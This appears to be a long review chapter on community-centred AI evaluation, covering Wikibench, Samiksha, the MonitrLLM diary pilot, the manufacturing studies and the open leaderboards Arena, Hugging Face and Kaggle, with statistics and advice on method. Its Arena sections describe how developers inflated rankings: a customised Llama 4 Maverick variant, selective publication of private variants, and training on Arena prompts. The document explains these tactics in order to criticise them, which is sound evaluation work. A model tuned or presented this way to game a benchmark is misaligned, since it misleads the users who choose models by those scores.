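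These criteria are sensible but would suit almost any chatbot. The partners had also said that a good answer should begin by asking for missing details and should take the user's family into account. Asking for details was hard to score because the test allowed only one reply per question. Considering the family has no criterion of its own, although raters could still reward it when they chose between two answers.

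In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) developed more specific criteria through workshops with 27 people: 10 blind or partially sighted people in the UK, 9 people from Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala. Each group discussed pictures of two objects that matter to it, and the researchers turned the comments into rubrics, or lists of yes-or-no criteria. An image had to meet every criterion to pass. A guide cane, for instance, needs a long straight body with white sections and must not look like a wooden walking stick, which is used mostly by sighted people.

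For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write its own rubrics. Its rubric for a braille notetaker, a device for reading and writing by touch, required a display for visual feedback, which is useless to a blind person. The participants also had preferences that the researchers could not have found in a reference book. Braille notetakers come with either an ordinary or a braille keyboard, and the participants wanted pictures to show the braille one because it represents their culture better.

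However, Johnson and colleagues left out of their rubrics any feature that people strongly disagreed about, such as red reflective tape on a cane. That made the rubrics easier to apply, but it hid the kind of disagreement that Wikibench keeps. For a third of the workshop images, participants had disagreed about whether the picture was acceptable.

### What the scores showed

On Wikipedia, Wikibench's new labels reversed a ranking of two models that rate how risky an edit is. The older model, ORES, was trained on editors' judgements of damage. Its intended replacement, Revert-Risk, was trained on which edits other people had undone. Revert-Risk's developers had tested both models on the record of undone edits and found Revert-Risk better, but on Wikibench's labels ORES scored 0.84 and Revert-Risk 0.79. The score is the probability that a model rates a random damaging edit as riskier than a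 random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

This is because people undo edits for many reasons. In one case an editor had repaired vandalism and the vandal kept undoing the repair, so Revert-Risk flagged the repair. By a rough calculation, a gap of 0.05 on 757 edits is a little over twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. ORES had an advantage because it learned from the same kind of judgement that the test used, but that is also the judgement the editors want the tool to make.

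For Samiksha, 23 native speakers rated answers from three models: Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and the Indian model Sarvam-M. They also compared the answers in pairs and gave their reasons in voice recordings. They preferred Qwen3 overall and liked Llama least. They marked answers down for missing information, factual errors (even subtle ones) and language-specific weaknesses. Hamna and colleagues describe these as general patterns, so the study doesn't show how often each model made each kind of mistake.

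*The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, by the Collective Intelligence Project, gives an example of a chatbot failure that an ordinary accuracy test would miss. A woman writes in a mix of Hindi and English that her husband sometimes hits her. She doesn't want him jailed and asks how she can be safe. The chatbot replies in English with a section of the law on domestic violence. A better answer, in her mix of languages, might offer a confidential helpline or explain that a court can forbid her husband to harm her, without sending him to jail.

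The raters were not doctors, and they said accuracy was the hardest thing to judge. Their accuracy scores therefore show whether an answer seemed trustworthy to an ordinary user, so a convincing mistake could score well. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that the larger version of Samiksha added a check by experts, who agreed with the community's judgements, but it gives no figure for the agreement.

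### Comparing people with an automated judge

Human rating is slow. *Pariksha* (2024), a forerunner of Samiksha, needed 90,000 human evaluations to compare 30 models in 10 Indian languages. The Samiksha team therefore tested whether GPT-4o and Sarvam-M could rate the answers instead. Both gave nearly every answer a high score. Their scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with the human raters' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For helpfulness, the correlation between Sarvam-M and the raters was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

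The average scores still put the three models in roughly the same order as the human scores. In the paired comparisons, all the judges ranked Llama last, but GPT-4o ranked Sarvam-M above Qwen3, the reverse of the human choice. Sarvam-M, which might have been biased towards its own answers, ranked Qwen3 higher. So an automated judge could identify the weakest model but could not reliably choose between the two best.

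The automated judges may not account for the whole difference, for two reasons. Their task was slightly different, because the raters chose between answers by personal preference, while the judges' instructions listed accuracy, safety and other criteria. The study also doesn't compare the raters with one another, and if two people rarely agree about an answer, no judge can agree closely with both. Hamna and colleagues interpret the wider spread of human scores as greater sensitivity to quality, but some of it may be disagreement between raters.

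Johnson and colleagues reported much better agreement, between 78% and 88%, when GPT-4o applied the community rubrics to 50 images of each object. Those figures look less impressive when compared with the score a judge would get by rejecting every image. The last column below shows that score, calculated from the share of images that the researchers accepted.

| Object | Images that met the rubric, marked by a researcher | GPT-4o's agreement with the researcher | Agreement from rejecting everything |
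|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o did better than rejecting every picture only for the guide cane. It recognised 22% of the acceptable pictures of the board game, and it accepted 17% of the boats although none was right. On individual criteria, it agreed with the researcher 98% of the time about whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time about whether the braille was valid. Testers should therefore check an AI judge on each criterion separately and have people assess the criteria it can't apply.

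### Returning the results

A ranking is of limited use to an organisation that runs a health chatbot. The organisation needs to know which questions got bad answers and why, which it could learn from the raters' spoken explanations. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) says the Samiksha team presented its results at an official event before India's AI summit and made a leaderboard. Those formats suit governments and developers, who can change a model or choose another, but the partners and raters also need a version of the results they can question.

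Wikibench made this easier by keeping the data on Wikipedia, where the editors could see all of it. At the end of the week, each participant compared the labels on ten edits with both models' predictions, and some suggested why the models had made mistakes. The editors also added a warning that the collection was not a representative sample of Wikipedia's edits, since it contained far too many damaging ones. Without the warning, someone might have used the data to estimate how common vandalism is.

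### What another team can reproduce

The score is the easiest thing to reproduce. Another team can run the same questions through the same models with the same automated judge, or recalculate the results for ORES from the published labels. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* describes Weval, a public platform that stores tests with their rubrics and prompts for others to use. If the scores match, the original calculation was sound and the same test can be run on later models. But a second team could reproduce GPT-4o's marks for Samiksha exactly, and those marks could still have little relation to the raters' views.

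A team can also ask new raters from the same community to judge the same answers. Agreement would show that the judgements don't depend on a few individuals. In the Wikipedia study, five extra editors helped to establish this. The Samiksha team could run a modest version of this check on its existing data by comparing the 12 raters who had also written questions with the 11 who had not. If new raters disagree with the old ones, the criteria may be unclear or the community may be divided. Recording each rater's labels and confidence helps to distinguish these two causes.

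When another community reproduces the procedure, the questions, criteria and scores should all be allowed to change. Rerunning Samiksha's Hindi questions in Sri Lanka would reveal little about Sri Lankan needs. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that a group there instead followed a small version of the same steps and found large gaps in how models perform. It also reports interest from Brazil and Uganda.

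Low scores alone don't prove the procedure worked, since a badly made test can produce them too. Better evidence would be that local people recognise the questions as their own, that new local raters agree with the first ones, and that the test finds faults a translated benchmark missed. The image workshops offer some evidence that the same procedure can work with different communities. The format worked with three groups, and all of them cared whether an object could serve its purpose and whether someone might mistake it for something else, though their detailed criteria had nothing in common. However, one research team organised all the workshops. If an independent team followed the written instructions with other members of the same community and arrived at similar criteria, that would show the result didn't depend on who ran the workshops.

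### How a community test goes wrong

A partner may speak for only part of a community. Testers can suspect this if the criteria change when they consult a second organisation, or if the participants are all young, educated or already keen on the technology. In India, for example, one partner wanted reassurance and another wanted references, so consulting the second would have changed the criteria. Open discussion doesn't solve this by itself, because newcomers may copy the labels of well-known colleagues, as one Wikipedia editor worried. Testers could prevent that by hiding other people's labels until an editor has submitted one. Reporting scores separately for groups with different needs, such as health workers and patients, also helps, because an average may not represent either group.

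Criteria can lose their meaning when testers simplify them for an automated judge. The scores then bunch together near the top, as they did in Samiksha, or the judge does well on colours and badly on the features that people care about most. The final list of criteria may also be so general that readers can't tell which community wrote it. Testers can compare the list with the original interview notes and have people score whatever it left out.

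Tasks also go out of date as health schemes end, medical advice changes, and people learn what to expect from a chatbot. Zent and colleagues discuss "criteria drift", in which people revise their idea of a good answer as they judge more answers. Wikipedia's editors did this within days, so they may have applied a looser definition to the earliest edits than to later ones. Repeated remarks from raters that a question no longer makes sense are a clear warning that it is out of date. The testers can add new tasks regularly, keep a fixed set for comparison, and have people relabel some of that set whenever the definition changes.

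Every change to the test needs a version number, so that anyone trying to reproduce a score knows which version produced it. Karya describes the larger Samiksha as having over 20,000 questions in four subject areas, while the Collective Intelligence Project counts more than 25,000 in six. Microsoft reports over 20,000 data points and 100,000 human evaluations. These figures may describe different stages of the project.

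Unpaid work can also narrow the range of people who take part. Samiksha's five partner organisations worked unpaid, which favours organisations with staff to spare. The researchers plan to pay partners in future. Payment can be uneven too. Participants in the image workshops got £75 in the UK but 500 rupees, less than £5, in India. Testers can spare community members from explaining the basics by first reading the community's published rules and guides, as Zent and colleagues recommend.

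Signs of overwork include slower replies, shorter explanations and fewer people checking each case. During the main week of the Wikipedia study, at least two editors labelled 79% of the new edits. After participants gave their final interviews and began to leave, the share for the whole collection fell to 57%. The researchers offered each editor $150, which some declined, so we can't tell from the study how many would keep labelling for a year without pay.

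## Collecting evidence from everyday use

The Samiksha and Wikibench teams gave people a set of questions or edits to judge. A community can also collect evidence without setting tasks. Its members use an AI system for their own work and record what they were trying to do, what happened and whether it worked. Their reports can reveal needs that no test writer thought of, but another team can't simply repeat the test.

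### From auditing algorithms to reporting conversations

The approach grew out of algorithm audits, in which outsiders investigate a system by studying its outputs. Experts usually run these audits and look for the problems they expect. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) argues that ordinary users can spot harmful behaviour that experts miss, because they see how a system behaves in their own lives.

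Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, had 17 people without technical training audit Perspective API, a widely used program that scores how toxic a comment is. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) explains the procedure. Each participant rated about 20 comments. A tool called IndieLabel used those ratings to predict how that person would rate a much larger set, then showed where Perspective API's scores differed from the predictions. The participant looked through the examples, chose some and wrote a report for the developers. The whole process took about half an hour.

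The participants found problems that experts had already reported, and some that had received little attention. For instance, Perspective API missed veiled forms of hate and flagged slurs that marginalised groups had reclaimed. The participants also disagreed with one another. Some objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when the writer meant it as an insult, while others didn't want the word in their community at all.

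Those participants still judged comments from an existing collection. MonitrLLM, whose creators include one of Lam's co-authors, uses people's own conversations with a chatbot instead.

### The MonitrLLM pilot

Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026), in *MonitrLLM*, describe a browser extension that works alongside ChatGPT. After a conversation, the user clicks an icon and fills in five fields:

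- a short description of the conversation
- its purpose
- how it went
- a link that lets others read the conversation
- a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5

The system uses the link to fetch the full transcript and stores it with the user's answers. Users don't need an account, and they can view or delete their reports at any time. The software is open source, so other groups can change the questions or adapt it to another chatbot.

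For the pilot, 26 students at a university in the north-eastern United States used ChatGPT as they normally would for two weeks. The researchers asked them to report conversations that seemed worth reflecting on, good or bad, ideally at least one a day. The students sent 206 reports, about eight each. Twelve were unusable because their links no longer worked, which left 194 conversations from 25 students.

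Two of the researchers independently sorted every conversation into categories. They read the student's stated purpose and account of the outcome before reading the transcript. They counted a failure only if the student's comments or rating indicated that the conversation had not met its goal. Then they discussed their differences until they agreed.

The average satisfaction rating was 4.19 out of 5, but 45 conversations, or 23.1%, failed. (Several of the paper's percentages, including this one, fit a total of 195 rather than 194.) About 12 conversations received a rating of 1 or 2, so at least 33 of the failures had a rating of 3 or more. A company that reviewed only conversations with low ratings would have missed most of the failures.

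| Type of failure | Conversations | Average rating | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misunderstood the request | 15 | 2.80 | It didn't recognise a quoted passage as a quotation |
| The student was dissatisfied for no clear reason | 11 | 3.18 | The writing "still sounded very AI" |
| Repeated attempts produced nothing usable | 10 | 2.60 | It kept writing new commands instead of correcting the old ones |
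| Factual error or invention | 7 | 3.57 | It invented details in a list of references |
| Refusal or inability | 1 | 4.00 | It couldn't work within Google Docs |
| Missing or inadequate sources | 1 | 4.00 | Only 4 of the 25 sources it found were useful |

The failure rate depends on how the coders treated mixed results. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, gave a rating of 4 and called the answers helpful but inaccurate about 10% of the time. Ojewale and colleagues treat this as a hidden failure, though another coder might call it a success with some mistakes. The form has no direct question about whether the student got what they needed. Adding one, with "yes", "partly" and "no" as answers, would leave less to the coders' judgment.

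Students also can't report errors they don't notice, so the researchers regard the seven factual errors as a minimum. An expert could check a random sample of the apparently successful conversations to estimate how many errors the students missed.

The students supplied the goals and judgements, but the researchers wrote the form and categories. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge this falls short of their own idea of community-centred evaluation, and they recommend designing the form with the participants next time.

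### Why longer conversations failed more often

Conversations with at least one follow-up message failed 30.0% of the time (36 of 120), compared with 12.0% (9 of 75) for those with a single message. The difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although conversations with the same student aren't fully independent.

Ojewale and colleagues interpret a long conversation as a sign of difficulty "rather than productive use". Their figures support this link, but 84 of the 120 longer conversations succeeded, and the median successful conversation had two student messages. A much larger study also suggests that follow-ups are often useful. Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups study conversations with its Claude models, and a Stanford group found that friction was common but often productive, because it led people to clarify what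 they wanted.

The pilot can't show why longer conversations failed more often. A long conversation might make the model's answers worse, a bad answer might make the student write again, or a hard task might cause both the length and the failure.

There is experimental evidence that spreading a request over several messages can itself cause failures. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on the same tasks, either giving them all the instructions at once or having a simulated user reveal them piece by piece. Average performance was 90% with complete instructions and 65% with gradual ones, and it fell even in two-turn conversations. Since the tasks were the same, their difficulty can't explain the drop. The models often guessed at missing details, answered too early and then stuck to their mistakes. However, the users were simulated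 and today's models are much stronger, so the drop may now be smaller.

In the pilot, many students probably wrote more because the first answer was bad. Two types of failure, which involve restating a request or trying repeatedly, account for 25 of the 45 failures. The paper doesn't report how many of these were in longer conversations, but by definition nearly all should have been. If all were, excluding them leaves 11 failures in 95 longer conversations, or 11.6%, close to the 12.0% for single messages. Students' attempts to repair bad answers could therefore explain the entire gap between the two rates.

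Task difficulty probably contributed too. Students sent follow-ups in 80% of coding conversations, which failed 32% of the time, but in 31% of brainstorming conversations, which failed 15% of the time. The pattern did not hold for writing and planning, which had the same follow-up rate (69%) but failure rates of 27% and 12%, respectively.

A larger study could separate these explanations by asking people to rate a task's difficulty before they start, then comparing long and short conversations about equally difficult tasks of the same kind. Until then, a developer can reasonably use length to decide which transcripts to read first. Making conversations shorter wouldn't necessarily make them more successful, because people might give up sooner.

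### Technicians and an assistant in manufacturing

Workers can judge things about an AI assistant that a general test would miss. In *It Doesn't Know Anything About my Work* (NeurIPS 2025), Watkins, Moss and colleagues studied an assistant already in use in a manufacturing setting. Workers who used the assistant helped evaluate it, an approach the researchers call participatory benchmarking. The researchers found that the workers' knowledge gave a more nuanced and accurate picture of how the assistant performed in practice and helped guide improvements.

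The abstract doesn't include the number of participants, scores or specific changes to the assistant. The study therefore supports consulting workers, but it's weak evidence about how much their judgements would change a result or whether the assistant improved.

*QA-TOOLBOX* (Manuvinakurike, Watkins and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, suggests why local knowledge matters. It presents a dataset for assistants that guide manufacturing technicians through a procedure. These assistants must understand the documents that specify it and keep track of actions and objects in the right order. An assistant might correctly explain how to fit a part but recommend doing so before the technician has finished the previous step. The technician would see at once that the explanation was useless at that point, even though it would pass a general knowledge test.

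Workers and managers may also want different things. In another project, described in *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (2024), the factory's management initially set out to increase production and shorten training, and wanted operators to share knowledge and follow standard procedures. The researchers involved operators throughout development and evaluation so that the assistant would meet their needs as well. An evaluation that measures only the factory's overall satisfaction may not show that an assistant pleases managers but gets in operators' way. Reports should therefore record the person's role, unless this would identify them to their employer.

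### Why the reports don't give rates or rankings

A single well-documented report, like that of the student who received 4 useful sources out of 25, can establish that a kind of failure happens, whether or not it is typical. Several similar reports can reveal an unmet need, such as for a coding assistant that corrects existing commands without replacing them. These findings are the most valuable result of the pilot, because the developer can investigate the problems and other evaluators can turn them into tests.

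The pilot's 23.1%, however, is the failure rate among the conversations that 25 students chose to report. Suppose a student has 100 conversations and 10 fail. If the student reports half the failures and a tenth of the successes, the researchers receive 5 failures and 9 successes, a failure rate of 36%. A student who is embarrassed about failures could instead report a smaller share of them than of the successes, which would make the rate too low.

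Comparisons within the pilot are also uncertain. Academic conversations failed 30.0% of the time and personal ones 21.7%, but the difference is only 1.2 times its standard error.

Ranking models from such reports would be riskier still, because people may use different models for different work. Two models might each fail on 30% of coding tasks and 10% of planning tasks. If coding makes up 80% of the first model's work and 20% of the second's, and planning makes up the rest, their overall failure rates will be 26% and 14%. The second model would look much better only because its users gave it easier work.

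The Brown University Data Science Institute (2025) published an argument that prioritising community-driven evaluation is the most effective way to end a cycle of confusing benchmarks. Such evaluation can correct for what a benchmark misses, but a buyer deciding which of two models is better still has to give both the same tasks.

### Making the evidence easier to reproduce

A second team can reproduce the analysis if it has the transcripts and the rules for coding them. It can also recruit new students and see whether they report the same kinds of failure, but it shouldn't expect to get 23.1% again, since the students, their tasks and probably the model will have changed.

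Ojewale and colleagues suggest automatically collecting a random share of conversations, with the user's permission, alongside the voluntary reports. Comparing the two would show how much the volunteers' choices affect the failure rate. Researchers can also sample use by surveying people at unpredictable times about their recent conversations. *Living the Novel* (2025) did this with two or three short surveys a day. The browser extension in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) prompts people when it detects a conversation that might have consequences, which suits a study of important decisions but would miss a failure the software classifies as trivial.

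Requiring participants to submit a set number of interactions gives weaker evidence than sampling their interactions at random. In *Say It My Way* (2026), blind users of the assistant Be My AI had to submit at least 25 interactions in the last seven days of a diary study. A quota produces more reports, but people still choose which interactions to submit and may start some conversations just to reach the total. Even a random sample would give a failure rate only for the people in the study.

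Each record should include the model and date. MonitrLLM's five fields don't include the model version. Participants in the diary study *One Is Not Enough* (2026) recorded which model they used for every entry and why they chose it. A future form could automatically fill in the model's name, the date and any tools that were switched on. If the chat product doesn't reveal the exact version, the form should mark it as unknown.

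Alongside collecting the students' reports, the team could give the same chat product a fixed set of 20 requests, five times each, at the start and end of the study. If more of the students' conversations fail later but the score on the fixed tasks stays level, the students have probably taken on harder work or changed what they report. With 100 attempts each time, changes of less than about 10 percentage points could easily be due to chance, so the fixed tasks would detect only a large change in the model.

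**Studies should save each conversation when the user submits it.** Because 12 links in the pilot were dead, the failure rate for the 206 reports could be anywhere from 21.8%, if all 12 conversations succeeded, to 27.7%, if they all failed. Patients in *More than Decision Support* (2026), a four-week diary study, could send screenshots instead of links. A saved transcript is easier to search than a screenshot, but participants must be able to delete either one, since some people may disable a link because they no longer want anyone to read the conversation.

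**Report how often the coders agreed.** The researchers in the pilot calculated the percentage of agreement before they discussed their differences, but the paper doesn't give it. A percentage can also look better than it is. If two coders each label 23.1% of conversations as failures at random, they will agree about 64% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

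Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Agreement on 80% of the conversations would give a kappa of only about 0.44. A low value would suggest that the coding rules are too vague for another team to apply in the same way.

A team that collects private conversations can publish its form, coding rules and totals, and let a second team code the transcripts under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic used a different method with its three outside groups. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations without reading any of them. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only categories and percentages. Anthropic has published these results for all three projects.

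This method covers far more conversations than a student study, but it relies on Claude to judge what people wanted and how the conversations turned out. Anthropic warns that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. The outside groups first tried their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's real traffic. A better check would be to recruit a few hundred users willing to share their conversations and their own accounts of the outcome, so that researchers could compare Claude's labels with what those users reported.

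## Open platforms where anyone can vote, add tests or submit scores

Open platforms rely on contributions from the public, as reports from everyday use do, but they can rank models because they handle every model the same way. Visitors to Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, submit questions and vote. Kaggle users write tests, and Hugging Face users submit scores.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

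A visitor to Arena types a prompt and sees answers from two models, which the platform chooses and labels only "Model A" and "Model B". According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop*, a report for investors, counts 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors by June 2026.

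Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena's *FAQ* describes the solution, the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates the strengths of all the models together. With ratings on the Elo scale familiar from chess, the probability that model i beats model j depends only on the gap between their ratings, R<sub>i</sub> and R<sub>j</sub>:

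P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>j</sub> − R<sub>i</sub>) / 400</sup>)

Suppose model A wins 64 of 100 votes against model B, and B wins 64 of 100 against model C. A 64% win rate corresponds to a gap of 100 points, so if C has 1,000 points, B has 1,100 and A has 1,200. Even though A and C have never been compared, the rating formula predicts that A would win 76% of their battles. Real votes aren't this consistent, so a program looks for the ratings that make all the votes most probable. A small lead means very little, since a model rated 20 points higher than another wins only about 53% of the time.

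### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on Arena's leaderboard with a version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", that was not the one Meta released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to optimise for human preference. Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder (2025).

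The 30-place drop may exaggerate the difference, because the gaps between scores were often marginal, according to The Decoder. Even so, anyone who chose Maverick because it ranked second got a different model, which voters rated lower.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later confirmed that the problem went beyond one leaderboard. He told the Financial Times that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun was not a neutral witness, since he was leaving Meta after a period of conflict and criticised much else about the company, but his account fits what was already public about Maverick.

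### Choosing the best of several variants

Companies can also gain an advantage while a model is still secret by testing many variants and publishing the score of only one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected 5,864 Arena battles between January and March 2025 with a program that asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main leaderboard, and none from academic laboratories. The researchers disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

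Testing several variants and publishing the best score raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. If a model wins about half of 1,000 votes, its win rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. Near an even match, one percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the rating has a standard error of about 11. A single variant has a 5% chance of scoring at least 18 points too high. With 27 variants, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95<sup>27</sup>, or 75%.

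The table shows the average amount by which the best score exceeds the true rating. It assumes that the variants are identical, that their errors are independent and normally distributed, and that the opponents' ratings are known exactly.

| Equal variants tested | Average excess with 1,000 votes each | Average excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
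| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to the real Arena leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a company that can choose to publish only the higher score benefits from that noise, in this case by about 8 points over the average of the two.

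The two sides disagree much more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also simulated the selection of variants and found far larger gains, although their summary gives about 100 points for 10 variants and their main text gives about 50 points for 20. Arena replied in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the simulation depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the scores vary. Arena's own simulation found a gain of about 11 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Arena's estimate is therefore more realistic for identical variants.

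However, real variants do differ. Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, and some of that gap may reflect a real difference in what voters liked. Arena argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if the model's users want the same things as Arena's voters. If they don't, the company may select a version that is better at winning votes but no better at the users' work.

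Fresh votes can remove the part of the gain that comes from luck if they replace the old ones. If a variant's first 1,000 votes put it 22 points too high and Arena adds 1,000 new votes while keeping the old ones, the variant is still about 11 points too high.

### The argument over data and the new rules

Companies also learn what Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the platform's data and Google 19.2%. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. Much of this dispute is about what counts as open. The study's published version gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with only open weights, a total of 38.6%.

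To test whether the data could help, the researchers trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. The version with none won 23.5% of its comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the platform. The version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%, while the score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. This shows that a model can improve greatly on Arena's kind of question without learning more general knowledge. Arena points out that a language model judged these answers, so the result doesn't show how human voters would have reacted. It also doesn't show that any company trained its models this way.

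Arena denied giving large companies special treatment. It said that LMSYS (2024), the organisation then running the site, had published its policy on unreleased models a year earlier, and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It nevertheless changed several rules:

- In July 2025 it began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that this makes the ratings fairer but widens their confidence intervals.
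- In September 2025 it added a filter for voters with statistically abnormal patterns. It also began marking a score as "preliminary" if the developer had tested the model anonymously, until enough fresh votes arrive after release.
- By April 2026, a developer that wanted a score on the leaderboard before release had to confirm in writing that the tested model was identical to the one it would release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also requires at least 30 days of access to the model.

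The written confirmation addresses the Maverick problem. But Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants in private, withdraw them and receive the results confidentially. Arena has not adopted the study's first recommendation, to publish every score permanently. It also sells evaluations to AI companies, so it has a reason to keep private testing attractive to them. If Arena published at least the number of variants tested for each released model, readers could judge how much luck might have helped.

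### Hugging Face's Community Evals

Hugging Face launched Community Evals in February 2026 to bring scattered scores together. Its website stores models and datasets in repositories, which are folders that keep a history of every change. A benchmark's owner adds a file called "eval.yaml" that defines the test in a format based on Inspect, AISI's testing software. Scores go into a folder called ".eval_results" in the model's repository, and the website collects them into a leaderboard on the benchmark's page. Hugging Face has to approve each benchmark, so registration isn't fully open. Community Evals began with a shortlist of four benchmarks, according to Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026).

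Anyone can submit a score for any model through a pull request, a proposed change to a repository. The score appears at once with a "community" badge, without waiting for the model's developer to accept it. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* lists the requirements for each badge:

| Badge | What it means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Community | Someone submitted the score in a pull request that is still open | Whether anyone ran the test correctly |
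| Source | The entry links to logs or another outside source | Whether the source supports the score |
| Verified | The test ran on Hugging Face's computing service with Inspect, and the entry carries a valid cryptographic token | Whether the settings suit the claim, and whether the model had seen the questions |

Hugging Face says that a verified badge proves a result can be reproduced. A score can earn the badge because the platform's computers produced it, which is good evidence that the test ran. But the conditions don't require a second run or a second team, so a developer could run the test itself and receive the badge. In *Get a verified checkmark*, the EvalEval Coalition, which is behind the Every Eval Ever format, instead uses "verified" to mean that an organisation sent the result through its own account, which confirms who reported the score.

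An entry without a verified badge can contain very little. The shortest example in Hugging Face's documentation gives only the benchmark, the task and a score of 0.412. The date, source, dataset version and setup notes are optional. Another team could run the specified questions but might have to guess whether the model had tools or how much reasoning it was allowed.

Developers can also close a pull request and hide its score. This lets them remove errors and spam, but also accurate results that embarrass them. The repository's history can help readers find a hidden score if they think to look there. A safer rule would keep disputed scores visible alongside the developer's objection.

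### Kaggle's Community Benchmarks

Kaggle, Google's website for data science competitions, launched a similar service in January 2026, but its users contribute tests instead of scores. *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle* (Aaron and Risdal, 2026) describes how users write tasks in code, group one or more into a benchmark and run it on a selection of models. Tasks can include images, tools, code and conversations with several turns. Kaggle provides free access, up to a quota, to models from Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others, and generates the leaderboard.

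On Kaggle, a task's code is its test specification, and the platform stores the models' exact outputs and interactions so that others can audit the scores. The launch announcement doesn't describe separate badges for verified and submitted results, but they would matter less here because the scores come from runs on Kaggle, not from users entering them. A user can still write a task with a wrong answer key, and the platform will then rank the models by how often their answers match that key.

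Because access is free, a teacher or a clinic with 30 good questions can compare several commercial models without paying each company. But Google runs Kaggle and makes some of the competing models, so users who need an independent result should repeat at least a few attempts elsewhere. The launch announcements of Kaggle and Hugging Face contain little information about uptake, and there are no figures for either service comparable to Arena's vote count.

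### What openness adds to reproducibility

Each platform lets outsiders repeat a different part of the evaluation.

| Platform | What another team can repeat | What it can't easily repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | The rating calculation, on the votes Arena releases | The full ranking, or the same visitors' judgements |
| Community Evals | The test in the benchmark's specification | A submitted run whose settings are missing |
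| Kaggle | The task's code and the scoring of stored outputs | Runs on a model that its developer has withdrawn |

Arena says anyone can audit its leaderboard because the ranking code is open and it releases part of the data. Outsiders can check the method, but they can't recompute every published rating without all the votes. Arena's public log of changes works better. In October 2026, Arena replaced a score for how well agents recover from failed commands. The old score counted only sessions where something had gone wrong, so an agent that made no mistakes got no credit. Arena explained the fault and promised to recalculate past scores, so readers can see why many models moved.

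Many contributors can expose variation that one laboratory would miss, provided their scores come from separate runs. Hugging Face accepts a paper or a developer's own model description as a source, so five entries could all repeat the same reported score. Readers should check that the entries link to separate logs before treating agreement as a successful reproduction.

### Unknown voters, unchecked submitters and neglected tests

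Arena's visitors include students, researchers, developers and enthusiasts, but nobody knows in what proportions, and the mix changes. Singh and colleagues cite a release of 33,000 prompts with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. Since November 2025, Arena has had separate leaderboards for fields such as medicine and law. These sort prompts by subject, not by author, so a medical question may come from a nurse, a patient or someone testing a riddle. Developers who build a test with a particular community at least record whom they consulted. A hospital can't determine from Arena's votes, even millions of them, whether the voters wanted what its patients want.

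Checks on contributors are also uneven. Arena's filter can catch people who vote at random, but it's less likely to catch someone who votes sensibly and favours a company whose style they recognise. Hugging Face can see which account submitted a score, but not whether its owner ran the test competently. Kaggle stores outputs, which makes mistakes easier to find if somebody reads them.

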